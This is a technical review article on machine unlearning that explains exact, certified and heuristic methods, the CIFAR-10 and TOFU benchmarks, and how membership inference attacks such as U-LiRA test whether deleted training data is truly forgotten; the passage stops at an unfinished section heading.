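# Does machine unlearning hold? Unlearned models under out-of-distribution inputs, membership inference and extraction attacks

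## What it means for a trained model to forget

Machine unlearning alters a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if its developers had never trained it on certain data. The computer scientists Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, but Cauwenberghs and Poggio studied how to remove training examples from a support vector machine, an early kind of classifier, more than two decades ago. Researchers now work on unlearning both for image classifiers, which pick a label from a fixed list, and for large language models, which write free text. It is harder to specify what a language model should forget, because a fact about a person may appear on a thousand web pages that nobody has listed, whereas a photograph in a known training set is easy to identify.

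### Reasons to delete

Privacy law was the main early motive for machine unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) ranks this right among the data rights that people exercise most often. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) says that 32 supervisory authorities took part in the checks behind the report.

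Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) treat it as an open question whether the right to erasure covers a model already trained on the data, though machine-learning researchers often assume that it does. Their paper, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, written jointly by computer scientists and legal scholars, adds that erasing a whole model because one person asked would probably stretch Article 17 too far.

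Copyright holders want deletion too. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites lawsuits by newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of the newspapers' content. It also mentions the €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which a court later overturned.

Developers may also need to remove bad data, such as wrong labels, outdated records, biased examples, or samples that an attacker planted to corrupt the model. The right result depends on why the data is being deleted. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that a developer removing a bias wants the highest possible error on the deleted examples, since the model should never repeat those predictions. For a privacy request, the same outcome is a defect, because conspicuously poor performance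 on one person's data reveals that the data was deleted.

Deleting the stored file achieves none of this, because training has already turned the file's contents into adjustments of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the example of a photograph of a cat that carries the label "chair". A network can fit this oddity during training and will then answer "chair" for that picture, which it would almost never do otherwise. The gap between those two chances is the example's memorization score:

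$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[\text{correct on } x \mid x \text{ in training}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x \mid x \text{ left out}]$$

"Correct" here means matching the label on file, even if that label is wrong. Deleting the photograph from the disk doesn't change the score. An engineer also can't look up the responsible weights and clear them like a row in a database, because nobody knows how to read individual training examples off a network's weights.

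The reliable way to make a model forget data is to retrain it without that data. This is very expensive for large models. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4. A company could collect deletion requests and retrain for many people at once, but it would still have to retrain repeatedly.

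### Three grades of unlearning

The *original model* is the one trained on all the data. The *forget set* holds the training examples to be deleted, and the *retain set* holds the rest. An unlearning method takes the original model and the forget set, often with some or all of the retain set, and produces the *unlearned model*. The standard for judging the unlearned model is the *retrained model*, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

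Because training randomly varies the starting weights and the order of the examples, two retrained models will differ, and there is no single retrained model that an unlearned model should match weight for weight. The comparison has to be between the range of models that unlearning might produce and the range that retraining might produce.

*Exact unlearning* makes the two distributions identical. Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a finite list of test prompts is not enough. One way to achieve exact unlearning is to plan for deletion in advance. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into shards, train one model on each and combine their predictions, so a deletion request requires retraining only the model whose shard held the record. This saves less computation when the forget set is spread across many shards, and each shard has to be large enough to train a decent model.

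Another way is to use a model simple enough to undo. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model whose fitted part depends on its data through sums. Deleting records largely amounts to subtracting their share of those sums and solving again, with a recheck of any choices that might change. The result matched retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 requests tested. The deletion guarantee covered every weight when the image features were designed by hand, but that model classified only 49% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Features from a large pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, though the guarantee then did not extend to that network's training data.

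*Certified unlearning* settles for closeness, with a proof of how close. The usual definition borrows its form from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much any one person's data can affect a result. Write $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the forget set, $A$ for the training algorithm and $U$ for the unlearning algorithm. Then $U$ is an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning algorithm for $A$ if, for every dataset $D$, every forget set $S$ and every set $R$ of possible models,

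$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

For any property a model might have, the chance that the unlearned model has it and the chance that a retrained model has it can differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

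The strength of the certificate depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The examples here ignore $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 1.11, so a property that 20% of retrained models have can appear in at most about 22% of unlearned ones. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the factor is about 148, so a property found in one retrained model out of 200 could appear in nearly three quarters of unlearned models without violating the bound. The bound also limits how well any attacker can tell unlearned models from retrained ones.

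*Heuristic unlearning* offers no proof that the model has forgotten, so the case for a heuristic method is only as strong as the tests it has passed. Most unlearning methods for deep networks are heuristic, as are nearly all the methods that researchers attack, because the proved bounds either rest on assumptions that deep networks violate or take too much computation to apply at scale.

There are two reasonable objections to using the retrained model as the standard. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so arriving at a particular set of weights cannot show that a model has forgotten anything. Goel and colleagues objected that retraining with slightly different settings gives different models, so a method might fail to match one retrained model and still have worked. Both are objections to comparing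 a single unlearned model with a single retrained one. They are less of a problem for the definition above, which covers the procedure and every model it might produce. But they do mean that nobody can confirm the definition is met by inspecting one unlearned model, which is usually all that is available.

### Removing influence and removing knowledge

Suppose a woman asks a company to delete a blog post that mentions her home address. The company trained its language model on the post and on a local newspaper article that gives the same address. Nobody has asked for the article to be deleted. Once the model has unlearned the post, how should it respond when someone asks where she lives?

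By the definitions so far, the unlearned model should do whatever a retrained model would do. The retrained model was also trained on the article, so it may well give the address. If the original model was more confident of the address because it appeared twice in the training data, unlearning should remove only that extra confidence. A model that refuses to answer, or confidently gives a wrong town, shows over-unlearning, which means it performs worse on the deleted data than a model that was never trained on them.

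The woman presumably wanted her address gone, which is a different goal from removing the influence of particular records. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the removal of records' influence "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. Unlearning in this sense should be judged against a model trained without *any* of the examples that carry the concept, whether or not they were in the forget set. Here that means a model that saw neither the post nor the article. Most papers use "unlearning" for both goals and often leave the reader to work out which one a result concerns.

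Meeting one goal does not guarantee meeting the other. If the forget set holds only typical examples that the model never memorized, perfectly removing their influence changes almost nothing and leaves all the knowledge in place, because a model retrained without them would do just as well on them. Conversely, a model that refuses every question about the woman may hide the address from ordinary users while failing the influence test badly, because a retrained model would not refuse.

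Removing the influence of training examples and removing dangerous knowledge also require different tests. Checking whether the forget examples still look like training data is a sensible test of influence. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that it is the wrong test for dangerous knowledge, since a model can pass it and still retain knowledge of the subject from other texts.

A further difficulty with the knowledge goal is that its standard is usually out of reach for language models. Developers rarely know every document that states a fact, and outside researchers may use a forget set that was never in the model's training data. Even a complete list of documents might not be enough. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman could still produce pictures that resemble him, because generative models combine what they have learned from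 other material. They therefore distinguish *removal*, which concerns the information in the weights, from *suppression*, which concerns the outputs. Output filters and refusals are both forms of suppression, and Xu and colleagues caution that a refusal alone does not establish that anything has been removed.

### The main methods

Nearly all the methods below are heuristic and start from the original model's weights. They differ mainly in what they push on.

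Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. It reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the model's error on the forget set instead of lowering it. The method has no built-in stopping point, and running it for too long wrecks the model.

NegGrad+, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced as a stronger baseline, runs gradient ascent on the forget set while training normally on the retain set to preserve the model's general accuracy.

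SCRUB, from the same paper, treats the original model as a teacher and the unlearned model as a student. It alternates between pushing the student's predictions away from the teacher's on the forget set and pulling them back towards the teacher's on the retain set. SCRUB+R, a variant for privacy requests, then rewinds to the saved version of the student whose error on the forget set is closest to a reference error, measured on similar images outside the training set.

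Selective synaptic dampening involves no further training. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) estimates how much each weight matters to the forget set and to the training data as a whole. It then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set, and shrinks them more when the disproportion is greater.

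Language models have their own family. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that plain gradient ascent soon reduced a language model to gibberish, and traced the trouble to a push that stays just as strong after an example is already forgotten. Their method, NPO, replaces it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

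Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the current model's probability of giving the forgotten answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, and the average is over the forget set. As the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ falls towards zero, the loss flattens and the updates shrink. NPO becomes gradient ascent in the limit where the parameter $\beta$ goes to zero.

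RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. At a chosen layer, it steers the activations for forget texts towards a fixed random direction and keeps those for retain texts near their original values. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts RMU with NPO, which acts on the model's output probabilities.

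In refusal training, the most direct method, the developer fine-tunes the model to answer questions about the forget set with "I don't know" or something similar. Unlike NPO, this specifies what the model should say instead.

### CIFAR-10 and TOFU

CIFAR-10, a common test bed for unlearning, has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, in ten classes such as dogs, ships and lorries. Researchers delete either a whole class or some of the images from one class. Kurmanji and colleagues found that when the aim was to remove a bias, the second task was harder for every method they tried.

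Retraining on CIFAR-10 takes little compute, so researchers can use retrained models as the standard of comparison. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of the training images and applied unlearning to each one 40 times, using a different forget set each time, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Nobody could do that with a large language model. The networks averaged only 73% accuracy on the test images, partly because each was trained on half the data. CIFAR-10 is an old and easy benchmark, but new work still uses it, including Bhattacharjee and colleagues' paper of December 2026.

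*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), is the counterpart for language models. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. A model is fine-tuned on all 200 and must then forget 2, 10 or 20. Since the authors do not exist, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data, so a second copy fine-tuned without the forgotten authors is a proper retrained model.

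The scoring compares the probability of several false answers with that of a reworded true answer, so that a model does not pass just by forgetting the exact sentence it learned. A statistical test then checks whether the unlearned model's scores resemble the retrained model's. None of the four methods in the original paper made models forget effectively. Zhang and colleagues later reported that NPO-based methods gave the first reasonable results when half of the data had to be forgotten.

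*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, and they built the data so that no outside source repeats the facts. This makes the test clean, but it is also TOFU's main limitation, because it leaves out cases like the woman with the blog post and the newspaper article. A good TOFU score is therefore decent evidence that the data's influence was removed, but only weak evidence about facts that a model picked up from many places.

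### What an attacker may see

Whether forgetting holds also depends on how much access an attacker has to the model. The weakest attacker sees only the label a classifier picks or the text a chatbot writes. A stronger attacker also sees the probability the model assigns to each label or word, and can detect a shift in confidence too small to change the output. An attacker with the weights, which includes anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can also read the internal activations and train the model further to see whether the forgotten information returns.

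An attacker's background knowledge also matters. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe an intermediate "gray-box" attacker who lacks the weights but knows the model's architecture or that a particular unlearning procedure was applied. They say that most published evaluations for language models assume an attacker who can only send questions and read replies, and that this understates the threat in most real deployments.

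The last position, which is easy to overlook, is that of an attacker who has the model from both before and after the deletion. This requires only a saved copy of an earlier release or a record of its answers. Exact unlearning offers no protection here, because it guarantees that the new model looks as if it had been retrained without the deleted data but doesn't limit what an attacker can learn by comparing the two models.

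An attacker in any of these positions may attempt *membership inference* or *extraction*. Membership inference is deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Extraction is recovering the content of the deleted data, such as the text of a letter or the picture of a face.

Hayes and colleagues assume an attacker who has the scores, the training and unlearning algorithms, and access to data of the same kind as the training set. Their membership attack, U-LiRA, uses all of this to build a separate decision rule for every example. Few real attackers would have so much access, but they assume it because privacy depends on the worst case, and we can infer very little from a weak attack's failure about whether the data are gone.

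## Membership inference as a test of forgetting

A network's weights don't show which examples shaped them, so researchers test forgetting with membership inference. An attacker gets the unlearned model and one example, and tries to tell whether the developer trained on that example and later deleted it, or never used it. If unlearning has worked, the attacker can do no better than guess at random.

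### The rules of the game

Hayes and colleagues define the game for a referee and an attacker:

1. The referee draws a training set from some source of data and trains the original model on it.
2. The referee chooses a forget set from the training set and applies the unlearning method.
3. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the referee picks an example from the forget set. On tails, the referee draws a fresh example from the same source, which the model has never seen.
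4. The attacker receives the example and the unlearned model. They know the training and unlearning algorithms and can draw more data from the same source, but they don't know how the coin landed.
5. The attacker guesses heads or tails.

The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of rounds in which the attacker guesses right, but it can be misleading. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) imagine an attack that identifies one user in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Its accuracy is 50.05%, which looks harmless, but it completely exposes that one user. They therefore recommend reporting the *true positive rate* (the share of real members that the attacker flags) at a very low *false positive rate* (the share of non-members that the attacker flags by mistake). Many papers also report the *AUC*,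 the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for an attack that only guesses.

In ordinary membership inference, the attacker decides whether the model trained on an example or never saw it. The attacker in step 3 has a different question to answer, so a verdict of "never seen" from an ordinary attack is not enough to show that unlearning succeeded. Hayes and colleagues list several papers that use roughly this test. They train a classifier to tell retained examples from test examples, and then apply it to the forget set.

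An unlearned model's output on a deleted example may resemble neither that of a model trained on the example nor that of a model trained without it. Suppose that models trained on a certain photograph give its correct label a probability of 99%, models trained without it give 80%, and the unlearned model gives 2%. An attacker looking for suspiciously high confidence will conclude that the photograph was never in the training data. An attacker who knows what unlearning does will conclude that the developer deleted it, because a model trained without the photograph would give the correct label a probability much higher than 2%. A test of forgetting therefore has to compare the unlearned model with models that were never trained on the deleted example.

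*Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) applies an ordinary membership inference attack to classifiers that have forgotten whole classes, to test whether it can separate deleted training images from test images of the same classes. A retrained model has seen neither group, so the attack should have an AUC of 0.5 on it. The AUC was close to zero, which means that the attack ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The paper suggests that this happened because the retrained model does not know those classes at all. Whatever the cause, a test that gives such an extreme score to a model that never saw the deleted data is a poor way to judge unlearned models.

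### One rule for all examples, or one rule for each

A *population attack* applies a single decision rule to every example. In a typical one, the basic attack in Kurmanji and colleagues, the attacker records the unlearned model's loss, a measure of its error, on forgotten images and on test images. The attacker then trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups and tries it on images held back from training. This takes little compute because it needs no model other than the one under attack.

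The weakness of inferring membership from loss is that some images are much easier to classify than others. Carlini and colleagues tested the simplest rule, which treats any image with a low loss as training data, on a CIFAR-10 classifier that had not undergone unlearning. The rule was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. A very low loss mostly showed that an image was easy to classify, whether or not the network had trained on it.

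A *per-example attack* builds a separate rule for each example. The attacker trains many *shadow models*, which are stand-ins for the target made with the same algorithms. Because the attacker controls the shadow models' training data, they can see how an image's score changes with how the image was used. The attack then compares an easy image's score only with other scores for the same image.

### How U-LiRA works

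The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) is Carlini and colleagues' per-example attack on ordinary models. Kurmanji and colleagues first adapted it to unlearning in 2023. Their attacker also runs the unlearning method on each shadow model, many times and with many forget sets, to learn how an image scores after a model has forgotten it. Hayes and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2023 paper, developed the idea into U-LiRA.

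Take an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, and write $\theta$ for the weights of the model under attack. The model could have come from either of two populations. $Q_u$ is the population of models that trained on $x$ and then unlearned it, and $Q_n$ is the population of models that never saw $x$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best possible test at any given false positive rate is to flag $x$ when this ratio exceeds some threshold:

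$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\theta \mid Q_u)}{p(\theta \mid Q_n)}$$

Nobody can compute the ratio directly, because that would require the probability density of one exact setting of millions of weights. The attacker therefore reduces the whole model to a single number, the probability $p$ that it gives to the correct label of $x$. Raw probabilities are awkward to work with, since most of a good classifier's probabilities crowd up against 1. Rescaling spreads them out:

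$$\phi(p) = \log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A probability of 50% becomes a score of 0, 88% becomes about 2, 99% becomes 4.6 and 99.9% becomes 6.9. Carlini and colleagues found that scores on this scale roughly follow a Gaussian (a bell curve), while raw probabilities and losses do not.

The attacker now computes the score of $x$ on every shadow model. They fit one Gaussian, with mean $\mu_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u$, to the scores from models that unlearned $x$, and another, with $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$, to the scores from models that never saw it. Finally they take the target model's score $s$ and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

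$$P(\text{unlearned}) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2) + \mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_n, \sigma_n^2)}$$

If this *membership probability* is above one half, the attacker guesses that the model unlearned $x$.

The Gaussian assumption saves a great deal of computation because the shadow models are needed only to estimate two means and two standard deviations per image. With it, Carlini and colleagues matched an earlier attack that assumed no particular shape, using 400 times fewer shadow models. But the attack weakens when the curve fits badly. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case where the unlearned scores form two humps but have almost the same mean and spread as the never-seen scores. U-LiRA's accuracy was about 58%, while a version that traced the actual shape of the scores reached nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 image, U-LiRA reached 50.1% and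 the other version 55.6%. It is therefore safer to treat a U-LiRA result as a lower estimate of what leaks than as the full amount.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes studies that use membership attacks to evaluate an unlearning method from studies of the risk posed by an actual attacker. Evaluation studies grant the attacker a lot of knowledge for this purpose, as U-LiRA does.

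### A worked example

Two invented images show how much a separate rule for each image can matter. The table gives the distribution of each image's rescaled score, where $\mathcal{N}(1, 0.5^2)$ is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5.

| | If never seen | If unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | $\mathcal{N}(1, 0.5^2)$ | $\mathcal{N}(2, 0.5^2)$ |
| Image B | $\mathcal{N}(2, 0.5^2)$ | $\mathcal{N}(1, 0.5^2)$ |

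A score of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 73% for the correct label, and a score of 2 to about 88%. The unlearned model's confidence is still too high on image A and is now too low on image B.

A population attacker pools the scores for the two images. Half of the unlearned scores centre on 1 and half on 2, and the same is true of the never-seen scores. The pooled distributions are identical, so no rule that uses the score alone can do better than chance, however large the sample. A developer who checks only the average score would also find that it matches retraining exactly.

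A per-example attacker uses a cut-off of 1.5 for both images, but guesses "unlearned" above it for A and below it for B. The cut-off lies one standard deviation from each mean, and 84% of a Gaussian lies on the same side of such a cut-off as its mean, so the attacker is right 84% of the time.

Suppose the target model gives image A a score of 1.9. After cancelling a factor that the two curves share, the heights are $e^{-(1.9-2)^2/0.5} \approx 0.98$ for "unlearned" and $e^{-(1.9-1)^2/0.5} \approx 0.20$ for "never seen". The membership probability is

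$$\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.20} \approx 0.83$$

For image B, the same score of 1.9 gives a membership probability of about 0.17.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Hayes and colleagues released their study in 2024 and published it at an IEEE security conference in 2025. They attacked the 10,240 unlearned networks described earlier, all ResNet-18s, which are fairly small image classifiers. Each unlearning run had to remove 200 random photographs from a single class, the set-up that had been hardest for membership attacks in Kurmanji and colleagues' work.

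Half of the networks served as shadow models and half as targets. For each of the 5,000 training images in the class, 128 shadow models had unlearned it and 128 were trained without it. The baseline was the basic attack from Kurmanji and colleagues, the strongest of the population attacks tested. It had an advantage over U-LiRA because its rule was fitted to the model under attack, while U-LiRA's was fitted to other models.

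With no unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. The two best unlearning methods were SCRUB and $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning, which trains further on the retain set while pushing many of the weights towards zero. The baseline's accuracy fell below 55% against these methods, so a developer might reasonably have concluded that they worked. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the baseline's. If the baseline was 5 points above chance, U-LiRA was right 60% to 65% of the time.

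SCRUB and $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning still hid a good part of what the original model revealed, cutting an attacker's lead from 28 points to perhaps 10 or 15. The population attack made it look as though they had hidden nearly all of it.

Both attacks rank the unlearning methods similarly, so a simple attack may be enough to tell which of two methods is better. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on this to justify testing its add-ons with simple attacks only. That seems fair for a relative claim, but a relative claim doesn't show whether the better method is good enough to use.

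The averages also hide large differences between images. Hayes and colleagues compared each image's membership probability before and after unlearning, averaged over 100 networks. SCRUB and $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning lowered this probability for most images, but every method raised it for some, so a deletion request made those images easier to detect. Unlearning could also expose images in the retain set. Hayes and colleagues repeated the SCRUB test on two other classes and again found some images with membership probabilities far above one half.

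### Results on a language model

Running U-LiRA on a language model takes a lot of compute, because every shadow model is another language model. Hayes and colleagues reduced this by fine-tuning copies of an already trained model, Google's PaLM 2, on a small dataset. The dataset contained 1,000 ordinary prompts with good answers and 300 extra items to be unlearned later. Of the extra items, 100 were random strings of characters, 100 revealed private details such as a named person's salary, and 100 gave false answers, such as that the Moon is made of cheddar cheese and cardboard. After fine-tuning, the model could complete all 300 from their prompts.

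They then unlearned one group of a hundred at a time, over ten epochs (passes through the data), and ran the attacks after each epoch. For the private details and the false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%. The population attack was far less accurate, and would again have suggested that unlearning had succeeded.

By epoch 2, U-LiRA could barely distinguish the random strings from strings the model had never seen. Its accuracy rose from epoch 3, and by epoch 10 the random strings were as easy to detect as before unlearning started.

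Hayes and colleagues trained their never-seen models on only the 1,000 ordinary prompts, whereas a proper retrained model would also have trained on the 200 extras that nobody had asked to delete. Some of the attack's success may therefore reflect those extras. With only ten shadow models on each side, the Gaussian fit is also rough. Still, neither problem explains why the random strings disappear at epoch 2 and then reappear.

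### Over-unlearning

This happened because the unlearning method raised the model's loss on the strings too far. Before unlearning, the loss was far below that of a model that had never seen them. The two matched at epoch 2, but the method had no stopping criterion, so the loss kept rising until it was far above the never-seen level and the two loss distributions had separated again.

This is *over-unlearning*. For a single example it can be written as a gap between two mean scores:

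$$g(x) = \mu_u(x) - \mu_n(x)$$

A positive gap means that the model still remembers too much about $x$. A negative gap means over-unlearning. If the two Gaussians have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the best accuracy an attacker can reach on $x$ is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{|g(x)|}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a Gaussian that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. With no gap, accuracy is 50%. A gap of half a standard deviation gives 60%, one standard deviation gives 69%, and two give 84%, as in the worked example.

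The formula uses only the size of the gap, so an attacker gains as much from a model that has forgotten too much as from one that has forgotten too little by the same amount.

The formula also shows why an average is a poor stopping criterion. According to Hayes and colleagues, SCRUB stops once accuracy on the forget set is close to accuracy on comparable images the model never saw. At best, this brings the average gap near zero. Images A and B have gaps of +1 and −1, which average to zero, but a per-example attacker still detects both.

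### Why the gaps are hard to close

Hayes and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. One is that models unlearn different examples at different rates. The random strings were sufficiently unlearned by epoch 2, when unlearning had hardly affected the private details. Rates also vary within a group, so any single stopping time will be too late for some examples and too early for others.

*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a "missing targets" problem. A method that raises the loss on a forgotten example should stop at the value a retrained model would give. But the developer would have to retrain the model to find that value, and even if they knew it, different examples would reach their targets at different times.

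The other cause is chance. Training feeds data to the model in small random batches, and their order affects the result. Hayes and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 image and produced 100 networks that had unlearned it and 100 that had never seen it, varying only the order of the batches within each group. For the networks that had unlearned the image, U-LiRA gave an average membership probability above 0.9. Yet the probability was below 0.6 for 20 of the 100, and for ten the attack gave the wrong answer. Whether a deletion request protects the person who made it therefore depends partly on a random seed, and a developer who runs the procedure once can't easily tell whether it did.

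Hayes and colleagues used the random strings to test whether giving each example its own stopping point would help. They first measured each string's average probability under models that had never seen it. During unlearning, they dropped a string from the batches as soon as its probability fell below that average, and they ended the run when they had dropped more than half of the strings. U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%.

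This happened because strings kept becoming less probable after they had dropped out. Hayes and colleagues think that the model was learning to give a high loss to any random string, so unlearning one string affected all the others. The result is discouraging because the developer in this experiment had the scores of models that never saw the data, which would normally be unavailable.

However, their procedure could only stop unlearning a string, not reverse the change once it had gone too far. The method in *Attribute-to-Delete* can correct errors in either direction. Georgiev and colleagues predict what a retrained model would output for each example, then train the original model to match those predictions. They make the predictions using data attribution, a family of techniques for estimating how a model's behaviour depends on its training data. On CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, a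 larger image collection, their method came closer to retraining than the existing methods they compared it with, using a small fraction of the compute that retraining requires. This suggests that much of the difficulty, at least for image classifiers, comes from not knowing which outputs to aim for. The method can only be as good as its predictions, though, and one standard way to obtain those is to train many models on random subsets of the data.

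### U-LiRA results since 2025

Newer papers increasingly report U-LiRA results for the methods they propose, and the numbers are all over the place.

*Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a method that looks perfect on average and still leaks. After 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images were deleted from a ResNet-18, the network classified 82.25% of the deleted images correctly, against 82.08% of the test images. This gap of 0.17 points is smaller than the retrained model's gap of 0.63. Yet the membership inference attack U-LiRA had an AUC of 0.749, the best result for privacy among the unlearning methods compared. If the scores followed Gaussians of equal width, that AUC would correspond to guessing membership correctly about 68% of the time. Li and colleagues describe this as strong privacy protection, but the AUC is still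 far from 0.5, the level of random guessing.

The method sorts forgotten images into two categories, those the original model classified with high confidence and those near the border between classes, and sets a different target for each. With all the images in a single category, the network still classified more than 95% of them correctly, so some tailoring clearly helps. Two categories are still coarse for 5,000 images, which may be why a per-example attack can still find so much.

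Methods that delete a whole class can leak too. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports U-LiRA accuracies between 67.7% and 98.3% for a range of methods that removed a class from CIFAR-10. The paper's own methods did best. It used only three unlearned shadow models and three retrained ones, whereas Hayes and colleagues had 128 of each kind for every image. Three values are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so small differences between the methods mean little, but a figure like 98% is harder to dismiss.

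The most reassuring results are from Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. They wrote their own version of U-LiRA and used it on random CIFAR-10 images from one class, much as Hayes and colleagues had done. The attack's accuracy was 50.2% against $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning and 53.75% against SCRUB, which is close to guessing.

Better training may account for much of the difference. Their networks classified at least 88% of images correctly, whereas Hayes and colleagues' averaged 73% and trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images that discourage memorization). *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. A network that does much better on its training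 data than on new data has memorized more, which makes membership easier to infer. The two studies also tuned the unlearning methods separately, so better training probably isn't the whole explanation. Still, the evidence suggests that Hayes and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures overstate how much a well-trained classifier leaks.

The reassurance holds only for typical images. Naderloui and colleagues next picked out 600 images that an ordinary LiRA attack could easily identify as training data and mixed them with 600 that it could not. After SCRUB had unlearned such a mixture, U-LiRA's accuracy on the vulnerable images was 62.8%. At a false positive rate of 1%, its true positive rate rose from 1.1%, about what guessing would give, to 8.6%. Naderloui and colleagues' own attack, RULI, reached 65.5% accuracy and a true positive rate of 11.8%. Random forget sets consist mostly of images that the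 model never memorized much, so an attacker has little to find. People with unusual data have the most to lose from failed unlearning, and an average over random images reveals very little about their risk.

$\ell_1$-sparse unlearning resisted membership inference better even on the vulnerable images, with a U-LiRA accuracy of 55.7%, but it also reduced accuracy on the retain set. The unlearned network correctly classified only 45% of the vulnerable images in that set, compared with 96% for a retrained network.

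Naderloui and colleagues also question what the game measures. In step 4, the attacker receives the unlearned model whichever way the coin lands. A good result therefore shows that deleted images are hard to tell from unseen images within the unlearned model, but not that the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one. To test the second property, they compared scores for deleted images from an unlearned model with scores for unseen images from a model that had gone through no unlearning. For $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning, RULI could tell these apart 81.1% of the time on the vulnerable images, compared with 54.4% in the original game.

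Georgiev and colleagues point out that an unlearning method will pass U-LiRA if it damages a model so badly that the model answers at random, because such a model treats deleted and unseen images alike. They propose instead measuring how far the unlearned model's outputs on each example differ from those of retrained models. A model that answers at random fails this test, but the test requires training the comparison models.

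## When a membership test gives the wrong answer

A developer who attacks an unlearned model and sees the attack fail will want to conclude that the model has forgotten the data. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The attack is close to the best one possible.
2. The examples used for comparison come from the same distribution as the forget set.
3. The average result holds for every person whose data the developer deleted.
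4. The score that counts as success is the score a retrained model would get.

All four can fail. Some failures make a bad unlearning method look good, and others make a good one look bad.

### Stronger attacks

Population attacks miss leaks outside CIFAR-10 too. Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, a newer kind of image classifier than ResNet, on the TinyImageNet dataset, then used SCRUB to unlearn randomly chosen pictures. A population attack was right 49.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. RULI was right 57.0% of the time, and it identified 6% of the deleted pictures at a false positive rate of 1%.

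RULI does not show the most an attack could reveal either, since its developers say that repeating it hundreds of times on only the most exposed examples could reveal more. Only certified unlearning limits what any attack can reveal.

### Comparison examples from a different distribution

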